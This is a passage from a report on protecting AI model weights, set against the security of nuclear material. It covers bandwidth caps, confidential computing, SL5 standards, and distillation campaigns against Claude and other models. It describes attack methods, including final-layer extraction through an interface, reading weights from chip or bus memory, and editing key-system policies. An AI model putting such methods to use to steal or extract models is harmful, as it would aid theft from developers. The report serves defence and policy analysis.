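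To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also improved its general ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

The ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle weights. It excludes attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company and by insiders who have that access or can request it. So Anthropic's account is not evidence that bandwidth limits would stop the attackers in RAND's top two classes.

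RAND found its experts deeply divided over limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some considered this an extremely useful way to prevent theft that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. For SL5, RAND goes well beyond a slow connection and recommends keeping the weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no link to the outside world. It also recommends strict rules on data transfer that keep even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Anthropic has said it may eventually need to isolate its weights this way, and describes its bandwidth limits as a step towards doing so.

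### Where size stops helping

Plutonium emits neutrons whatever its owner does. A smuggler can shield plutonium or uranium with lead, but the lead absorbs only part of the radiation and leaves the material as radioactive as before. A bandwidth limit, by contrast, is a setting that an engineer, or an intruder with enough control, can change. If someone lifts it, even by mistake, the transfer times in the table fall from months to minutes. Staff also have legitimate reasons to ask for exceptions, such as moving a large file quickly, and in its 2025 report Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among the work still to do.

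A thief can also reduce the amount of data to copy in two ways, neither of which would shrink a bomb's worth of plutonium. The first is to round each weight to fewer bits, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, about 3.6 times as much as the published file. A developer who keeps weights at 16 bits should therefore base its limits on the smallest version worth stealing. Rounding saves less when the weights are already stored at few bits. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company trained the model to work with weights of about 4 bits, so the compact file is the product itself, and rounding it further would probably do more damage. The second way is to settle for a smaller model from the same developer. Copying DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take less than a fifth as long as copying DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

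A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and it emits no radiation for a portal monitor to detect. Guards have to look for the device itself, which resembles things people carry every day. The usual answer is to ban all such devices. AI Frontiers describes this practice in rooms that hold highly classified material, where staff may not bring in phones, cameras, USB drives or even fitness trackers. RAND recommends banning unauthorised devices from SL4 upwards and adds routine, rigorous device inspections at SL5.

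These rules only help if the weights stay in places that enforce them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a cross-industry group working towards SL5, reported that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Anyone who walks out with such a laptop has the weights, however slow the data centre's outbound connection is. Thiergart also pointed out that an important training method may be only a few lines of code, so its size doesn't protect it.

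The hardest problem for a bandwidth limit is that an AI company earns money by sending data out. Suppose one server produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its users. At about four bytes of text per token, that is roughly 3.5 gigabytes a day, well within a cap of 10 gigabytes. But a thousand such servers would send out 3.5 terabytes a day, more than three times the size of the trillion-parameter file, and images or video would add far more. This may explain part of the disagreement among RAND's experts, since a strict cap looks easy to meet for one server that sends only text but impossible for a whole company.

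Monitoring the company's total traffic would not solve the problem, because a small percentage of a very large flow is still a lot. A yearly balance fails at a large reprocessing plant for the same reason. If the thousand servers' total output varied by 10 percent from day to day, an extra 350 gigabytes, about a third of the file, would look normal. Unusual traffic is much easier to notice on a connection that normally carries little, so a developer does best to isolate the machines that hold weights, give them as few routes out as possible, and limit and monitor each route separately. It also has to allow for its own large transfers, such as sending the weights to another data centre.

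Full isolation would remove the need for bandwidth limits, but a model that answers customers over the internet cannot be completely cut off from it. RAND exempts the copies that serve customers from its isolated network and calls for more research on how to protect them to the SL5 standard. Thiergart's open questions included whether a company could still run its models for customers at SL5.

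## Weights in constant use and nuclear material in storage

The operator of a plutonium store can isolate it almost completely, because nobody outside needs the plutonium. Britain has about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium at Sellafield, much of it decades old. In January 2025 the government decided to convert it into a stable form for burial instead of using it as fuel. Some of the plutonium has decayed into americium, which makes the stock harder to handle, but the owner loses no sales by keeping it locked up.

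Developers earn money from weights only while the weights are in the memory of AI chips answering requests. Researchers also need them every day to test the model, train it further and study how it works.

### How a developer serves a model

Most of the handling of the weights happens before the first request arrives. The developer stores them as an encrypted file, often in a cloud provider's storage. When a server starts up, a program fetches the file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and copies them into the memory of the AI chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the program has to split it across several. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of NVIDIA's B200 chip as 183 gigabytes. A file the size of Kimi K3's, at 1.56 terabytes, would need at least nine of them.

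A user's prompt then reaches the server over an encrypted connection. The serving software decrypts it, converts it into numbers called tokens and passes them to the chips. Each chip combines these numbers with its own part of the weights and exchanges intermediate results with the other chips over fast links. Together the chips produce one token, then repeat the calculation for each further token until the answer is complete. The server sends back the text, and the weights stay in memory for the next request.

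Encryption cannot yet cover the calculation itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and a developer, explains that the chips need full access to the weights, the input and the output. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted numbers, but these are still impractical for models of this size.

The developer often doesn't own the building or the machines. It may rent servers from a cloud provider and run its own software on them, or let the provider sell access to the model through a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. *Security Model*, a document by Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, describes the infrastructure provider as highly privileged because it can read anything in a server's main memory unless the server is protected by confidential computing. Confidential computing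 systems use hardware to block the provider from part of the machine.

| Stage | Ordinary server | With confidential computing | Who administers it in a rented data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Encrypted | Provider runs the storage; developer controls the key |
| Decryption at start-up | Readable in main memory | Readable only inside a protected region | Developer's program on the provider's machine |
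| Loading onto the chips | Readable on the server's internal links | Encrypted on those links | Developer's program; provider owns the links |
| Answering requests | Readable in chip memory | Readable inside the chip, with outside software locked out | Developer's program; provider has physical access |
| Sending the answer | Weights not included | Weights not included | Provider's network |

One set of chips can answer only a limited number of requests at a time, so the developer loads the same weights onto many sets. If it needs a thousand sets to meet demand, a thousand readable copies exist at once, perhaps in several countries and in several companies' buildings. Each new data centre receives the whole model, whereas a plutonium owner who opens a second store has to divide the stock between the two.

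The copies also stay in place for a long time. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts this with training, when the weights keep changing and usually sit in a few tightly managed clusters. A finished model may answer millions of requests while its weights stay the same, so an attacker who captures part of it one day can come back for another part later. The paper cites one attack that reconstructed a model exactly from recorded traffic between a server's main processor and its AI chip, and another that used idle moments on the same connection to read the chip's memory without interrupting the model.

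### Confidential computing

Confidential computing creates a protected region that even the server's operating system cannot read. The hardware also proves what software is running inside, a step called attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer can use that proof to release the key to its weights:

1. The protected region starts up, and the hardware computes a hash of the software in it.
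2. The hardware signs a report containing this hash and a new public key that belongs to the region.
3. The region sends the report to the developer's key management system, which checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
4. If they match, the system encrypts the key to the weights so that only this region can open it, and sends it back.
5. The region decrypts the weights and loads them onto the chips.

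The cloud provider's software carries all these messages but cannot read the key. If someone changes the program, its hash changes and the system withholds the key.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but considered it not yet ready for production as of mid-2024. It is now on the market, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service that uses it. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, was the first system to extend the protection across a whole rack, including 72 AI chips and the links between them. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's version. But Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most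 models still ran without it.

They blame the delay it adds, which they put at 10 to 20 percent. Measurements on recent chips are lower. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that NVIDIA's older H100 chip processed 4 to 8 percent less with the protection on. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same B200 server with and without it, and found a loss of about 1 to 3 percent when answering requests. This is consistent with the figure NVIDIA advertises in *Confidential AI Solutions*, up to 98 percent of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure, but they also report losses of 30 to 40 percent with badly configured software.

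Much of that larger loss comes from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the chip. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In an artificial test that sent about 181 commands for every token, each token took 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. Training lost 10 to 13 percent of its speed, because the chips exchange far more data and have to encrypt it. At that rate, a 90-day training run would take roughly 10 to 13 days longer. But they tested only one server with eight chips, and frontier training runs use many thousands of chips.

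Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A flaw in the approved program could still leak the weights, and so could malicious code that an attacker inserted during development. An attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account may not need to attack the protected region. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the attacker could instead edit the access policy of a cloud-based key system and then decrypt the stored file. Keeping the key system inside the protected region removes this weakness but is difficult to engineer.

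Physical attack is another gap. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in the chip's memory, but Jain and colleagues say they are readable there because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. Jain and colleagues are probably right, since the encrypted channels that Asad and Grunseid list all carry data to or between chips. *CloakLM* proposes scattering the weights around the memory so that a thief who reads it directly gets them out of order, though this would only make theft harder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its memory, but RAND requires protection against physical attack for SL4. A cloud provider's own staff are best placed to open a chip package, and confidential computing is supposed to shut them out.

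The technology may also lead developers to put their weights in more places. NVIDIA has published a design for running a developer's secret weights on a customer's premises while the developer keeps control of them. This would protect each copy better than an ordinary server, but it would give many more people physical access to a copy.

### The cost of strict protection

Encryption slows the machines only slightly, so most of the burden of SL4 and SL5 would fall on the people using the machines. RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than lower levels. At SL5, security would take priority over keeping the service running. If a critical fault stopped the model, for example, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose it. RAND's experts disagreed most about such measures. Some insisted that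 weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, describes what the strictest security level might mean for daily work. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Staff would have to test and sign all code before running it there. The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so researchers could not work as they usually do, typing a command and using the result to decide what to try next. Experiments that do not use the weights could run under looser rules on a wider network, also isolated from the outside world.

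Training across several sites would become much harder. Enclaves could not connect directly, so staff would have to move any large amount of data between them on encrypted disks. The draft suggests exchanging training updates by disk once a day, but acknowledges that multi-site training may still be infeasible.

The public could not access anything on this network, so a developer could not sell the protected model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the most advanced models to create more value by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. A developer that depends on selling its best model could not use this design to protect it.

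Estimates of the burden on staff are judgements rather than measurements. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that dividing up information as strictly as American secret programmes do would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only the small groups working directly on the frontier models. Both could be right if the developer can build tools that let other staff use the models without being able to copy them.

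In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the American government own them. Nevo also argues that a company that pays for such security on its own falls behind competitors that don't. Guarding stored plutonium costs money too, but it doesn't slow down research.

### Nuclear material in use

People also work with nuclear material outside the vault. Smirnov stole uranium from a plant that was processing it, so it may be fairer to compare weights in use with nuclear material in use.

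Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, as do American and British submarines. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, and a person can carry a piece of it. After use in a reactor, it becomes so radioactive that a thief would need heavy shielding to survive handling it. Some submarine cores also stay sealed inside the hull for the life of the ship. A reactor is therefore a poor model for an AI server, because use makes reactor fuel harder to steal, while weights have to be readable to be used.

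Critical assemblies are a better match for research on weights. These are experimental reactors that run at almost no power, so their fuel stays barely radioactive, and researchers can rearrange it by hand and reuse it for years. One in Tokai, Japan, had about 330 kg of plutonium, roughly 41 significant quantities, until Japan sent it to the United States in 2016 along with the assembly's highly enriched uranium. Governments have used such removals as a main way to reduce the number of sites that hold this material. An AI developer can keep its weights in fewer places, but it cannot remove them from the researchers who are studying the model.

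Serving a model to customers most closely resembles running a reprocessing or fuel plant. The plant's staff work with plutonium every day, using remote equipment or gloveboxes, and the operator loses output if security stops the line. Engineers designed these barriers mainly for safety, but they also let people work on plutonium without having it loose in their hands. The software interfaces that RAND recommends for weights similarly let staff run a model or train it further without giving them the file.

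Weights are easier to contain than plutonium in one respect. A fuel plant has to ship plutonium because its product contains it, while an AI company sends out only answers and can forbid the weights to leave the serving machines. (Customers can still learn something about the model from its answers, which is a separate problem.) But weights can be moved to new sites much faster. A developer can load them in another data centre in hours, and the staff there may work for someone else. Only a few countries have plants that handle plutonium in bulk, and a new one takes years to build.

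Nuclear material in storage can be poorly protected even though nobody is using it. In November 1993, submarine fuel awaiting use was stored at a shipyard in Murmansk with hardly anyone watching it. Thieves got through a hole in the fence, broke a padlock on the storage building and took fuel containing more than 4 kg of enriched uranium.

### Storing a model like plutonium

Retired models are the best candidates for a vault. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but weights that no longer serve customers don't need to be on a running server. The developer can encrypt them and lock up the key. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key system offline, or "cold", and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights.

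A thief who copies only the encrypted file cannot use it, so an inventory's failure to reveal the copying matters much less. The developer then has to guard the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. A limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of a terabyte file for months does nothing to protect a file that small. For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends generating the key inside protected hardware and keeping it there. Unlike an owner of plutonium, the developer can also make the stored model permanently unreadable, with almost no effort or expense, by destroying every copy of the key.

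This protection depends on the encrypted file being the only copy left. Training usually leaves readable weights outside the protected region, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying them once the encrypted version is ready. Old backups can also defeat the protection.

Unreleased models may be more valuable to a thief, but they are harder to put in storage. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that they are the most valuable models to steal because they include future products and specialised models for AI research. But developers are testing and using them. A developer could cut them off from the internet, since they have no outside customers, but it could not leave them unused. They would be more like plutonium in a critical assembly than plutonium in storage.

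A developer may also learn how dangerous a model is only after training it. Nevo proposes small secure data centres that could run models but not train them, partly so that developers could move such models there in an emergency. The move would protect a model from then on, but would not undo an earlier theft. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A thief taking 10 gigabytes a day could copy a file the size of Kimi K3's in less time than that. To avoid leaving the model exposed before the switch, the developer would have to train it under strict protection from the start, and accept slower training before knowing whether the model needed that protection.

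## Capabilities that leak through a model's outputs

A model's outputs are examples of its capabilities, whereas the electricity a reactor produces carries no information about how to make plutonium. Someone who buys a thousand solutions to programming problems from a model can use them to train another model. A developer that sells access to its model therefore supplies such training examples even if it keeps every copy of the weights secure.

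A limit on outbound data does little to stop this kind of leak. If a rival collected 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, the text would total 64 gigabytes, about 4 percent of the size of Kimi K3's weight file. A thousand servers, each producing 10,000 tokens a second, would send out that much in under half an hour.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts and stores the answers. During training, the student predicts each token of an answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. A number called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the teacher's output, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss.

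At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. If the student's developer can see all those probabilities, the loss at that position is:

loss = −Σ T(w) × log S(w)

Here T(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w, S(w) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the developer can see only the text, the loss is:

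loss = −log S(y)

where y is the token the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose the teacher gives "rise" a probability of 60 percent, "increase" 30 percent and "fall" 10 percent, while the student gives them 40, 20 and 40 percent. If the student trains on the full probabilities, its loss is 1.12 (using natural logarithms), and this would fall to 0.90 if it matched the teacher exactly. The student learns from this one position that "increase" is a good alternative and "fall" a poor one. From the text alone, it learns only that the teacher wrote "rise". But if the teacher answered the same prompt many times, the text-only loss would also average 1.12. Hiding the probabilities therefore increases the number of answers needed for distillation but does not prevent it.

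Written reasoning is especially useful to a student model. If the teacher model answers only "408" when asked for 17 × 24, the student can imitate the result but doesn't see the method. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, the student can learn each step. Several developers therefore show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. This protection can have gaps. Researchers at the security company Xint found a flaw that let them move reasoning between OpenAI's models. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that this could make distillation cheaper.

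The teacher can grade the student's own attempts instead of writing the answers. The student's developer can then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The teacher can also write the exercises.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

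### Recovering parameters through an interface

Distillation gives the student some of the teacher's abilities but none of its weights. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an ordinary customer could also recover some of a model's weights.

Their method relied on the last step of a language model's calculation. The model represents the text so far as a list of a few thousand numbers, then multiplies the list by a large table of weights, the final layer, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only a few thousand independent ways because they all come from the same short list. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can count those ways to find the length of the list, and can then work out the final layer up to an unknown change of coordinates.

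For under $20, the researchers recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They learned the length of the list in the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features that had made the attack cheap, one that revealed probabilities and one that let customers adjust individual tokens' scores.

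The final layer is a small part of a large model, with about 930 million of the 685 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V3, or 0.14 percent. The method also does not extend to earlier layers, because their effects on the scores are not a single multiplication. The method showed that an interface can leak exact weights, but someone who wants the model's abilities gets far more from distillation.

### The disclosures of 2026

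In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that outsiders were distilling their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed account. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts.

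All three companies wanted Claude's distinctive abilities, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to grade answers against set criteria. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, evidently because it valued the newest model's answers more.

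A single request of this kind may look like any other customer's. Anthropic says it recognises a campaign by the pattern of hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. This is difficult because the 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach.

According to Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. OpenAI wrote to members of a House of Representatives committee about continuing attempts by DeepSeek.

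The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum to federal agencies, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* identifies as NSTM-4. In it, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but named no company. The government promised to share information with developers, help them draw up best practices and explore ways of holding the distillers accountable. Uren called these measures reasonable but unlikely to stop Chinese developers, and thought the government should have strengthened its controls on chip exports.

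In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), their joint advisory, the agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

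Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates, but not for the original versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published under a permissive licence, so Moonshot would not have needed fraudulent accounts to use it. These errors make the advisory a poor guide to which model contributed what, but they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen. Anthropic had already reported three of them from its own records.

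China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July, it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

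The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the American agencies accept that it is legitimate in itself. The agencies object to false accounts and violations of terms of use, and the Chinese statements do not address these objections.

### How much of the ability reaches the student

According to the White House memo, models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks. The quotation comes from Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). The memo gives no measurements, but researchers have made some on smaller models. A common measure is the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes:

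gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

If a student scores 40 on a test before distillation and 70 afterwards, and the teacher scores 80, distillation has closed 75 percent of the gap.

The share of the gap with its teacher that a student model closes varies widely by skill. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports on students trained to summarise and classify text, each with fewer than a billion parameters and small enough to run on a personal device. They closed 92 percent of the gap in summary length but only 12 percent of the gap in faithfulness to the original text. A student could therefore look much like its teacher while being considerably less reliable. However, the measure is unstable where teacher and student were already close, so the highest and lowest figures deserve some caution.

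Some tasks transfer much better. In *D-Skill* (2026), a capable model compared the teacher's and the student's attempts at the same tasks and wrote instructions for the student, which received no training. This closed 75 to 95 percent of the gap on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles, without access to either model's weights. But instructions can improve only how the student approaches a task, for example how it plans or checks its work, and cannot supply an ability it lacks, such as deeper calculation.

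The student's size matters too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave students the beginning of a piece of correct reasoning and tested whether they could complete it. A student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded about 71 percent of the time, and one with 4 billion about 92 percent. A large developer has much bigger students than these, so it may be able to use more of what a teacher reveals. A better teacher usually helps as well. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that when one teacher was much better than another, its advantage generally outweighed any difficulty a small student had in following it. On some tasks, however, at least one student performed worse after distillation than before.

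None of these experiments resembles a frontier developer training on millions of Claude's answers, and none accounts for what the student could have learned without the teacher. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) offers a better comparison. It measures how much a teacher gained from reinforcement learning, subtracts how much a student gained from distillation, and calls the difference the transfer gap. It also compares the distilled student with an identical one trained directly with reinforcement learning. Measuring how much of Kimi K3's capability came from Claude would require a second Kimi K3 trained without Claude's answers, which only Moonshot could make.

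*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that distillation shapes a student model only in the behaviors that its developer observes in the teacher and trains on. Matching the teacher's score on one test is therefore weak evidence about a student's abilities that neither the training data nor the test covered.

This also limits the danger. If the teacher refuses to help with weapons, its answers contain no weapons advice for the student to learn, whereas a thief with the weights could try to remove the refusals. The limit is partial because general skill at programming or reasoning can also serve harmful purposes. Anthropic warns that the student is also unlikely to acquire the teacher's refusals, since people collecting programming answers have no reason to copy them.

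The evidence about Chinese companies as a whole is mostly testimony. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. The project shows that distillation takes place in the open and that even a small set of answers seemed worth using. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

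Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published before the September advisory, argued that the scale of the campaigns shows distillation is valuable to these developers, but that the public record did not yet show how central it was to any of them. The advisory did not settle this question, because it infers that distillation is the core of their strategy largely from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. The number of queries shows how much a developer wanted the answers, but not how much the answers improved its model.

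A developer's progress after losing access to another model's outputs is better evidence of how much those outputs matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' improving defences against distillation. If that is right, losing the American models' answers slowed Z.AI down. But Z.AI released a smaller model the same week, so it could still make progress. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers a good deal of time and money, but most of what a frontier model requires still has to come from their own chips and engineers.

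### Stolen training methods

A rival can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a new network structure, a better way of cleaning training data or a method for improving a model after its main training.

Such methods can be worth as much as a large number of chips. The RAND researchers cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as the leader to match its results. A thief who obtained the leader's methods could avoid most of that extra computing and keep using the methods in later models,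 whereas a stolen weight file provides only one model, which will eventually be out of date.

Insights are also harder to guard than a weight file, which sits on servers, because a method may be recorded in a developer's code and documents and known to its staff. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They believed even amateurs could use some routes, such as former employees and exposed passwords. Some insights leak through the product itself. Once customers could use a model that reasoned at length before answering, competitors knew such a model was possible and could try to build one.

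RAND's main remedy is dividing up the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. At the highest levels, this would mean isolated workplaces and limits on researchers' travel, a heavier burden than protecting weights alone. Developers would still need to secure the weights, because a thief can learn some of a developer's methods by studying them.

The closest nuclear parallel to a stolen training method is leaked information about how to make a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists copied the design but did not test a bomb until August 1949, because the country first had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium.

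A. Q. Khan's theft is a closer match. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges back to Pakistan. Like a training method, the designs showed how to produce the scarce item, in this case enriched uranium. Pakistan still spent years buying parts abroad and getting the machines to work.

In both fields, stolen knowledge speeds up a capable programme and does little for anyone else, but the equipment needed to use it is easier to get in AI. Companies buy and rent chips in large numbers, even if export controls make the best ones harder for some buyers to get. A would-be bomb-maker has no legal market in which to rent an enrichment plant. Leaked methods are therefore likely to spread further in AI, at least among companies that already train large models.

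### What perfect weight protection would leave open

Perfect protection against weight theft would help most with a model the developer had not released. The model's answers would stay inside the company, so outsiders would have nothing to distil, and a rival would have to steal the methods instead. Once the developer sold access, weight protection would still keep thieves from removing the model's refusals or running it without supervision, but it would not stop customers from collecting answers to distil.

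AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters review, covers more than 80 papers and patents. It describes Chinese military researchers who used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, which did not require stealing the models' weights.

Defending against distillation is also more like fighting bank fraud than guarding a vault. The American agencies advise developers to watch for unusual accounts and patterns of use, to make suspected distillers' answers subtly less useful for training, and to compare what they see with other companies. Every measure risks affecting honest customers, since a heavy user may only be running a large business. An expert who inspected a developer's access controls, network limits and locked rooms could find them all excellent while a competitor was distilling the model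 by querying it as a customer.

Nuclear security has no equivalent of this work, because nobody can obtain plutonium from the electricity a reactor produces. Nuclear cooperation that covered only the material left few gaps, but an agreement that covered only weights would omit two ways of acquiring much of a model's capabilities.

The existing cooperation on distillation cannot fill that gap because it consists of American companies sharing limited information about campaigns they attribute to Chinese companies. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that the American companies are unsure how much competition law in the United States allows them to exchange. The American and Chinese governments have not agreed that distillation is an offence. AsiaOne reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as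 standard practice and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

An agreement limited to weights may be easier to reach because neither government would defend breaking into a data centre to copy a model. It would be most useful against terrorists and criminals, who would want help with tasks that the developer has made the model refuse. It would do much less for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival, because the rival could keep learning from the model's answers without breaking the agreement.

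## What a thief must still do after the theft

A group that steals plutonium or highly enriched uranium still has to process the material into a usable form, build a working device and deliver it to a target. A group that steals a model's weights needs compatible chips, software to run the model and people who can operate both, and it can arrange all of these before the theft. Governments therefore have longer to react to a theft of fissile material than to a theft of weights, provided they know the material is missing.

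### From stolen material to a weapon

Experts disagree about how hard it would be for terrorists to build even a crude bomb. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) think a non-state group probably could not build a modern weapon but might manage a crude device using public information. According to the US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a crude device would probably be unreliable, have a low and unpredictable yield, and be prone to accidental detonation. In a major city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

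A sceptical chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that terrorists would have to clear a long series of difficult hurdles. A plot with ten stages and a 50 percent chance of success at each would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Any accomplice could also betray the group or sell it useless material. However, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the stages are independent, and a group competent enough to pass one stage is more likely to pass the next. The National Academies also expect that help from a state would substantially raise the chance of a working device.

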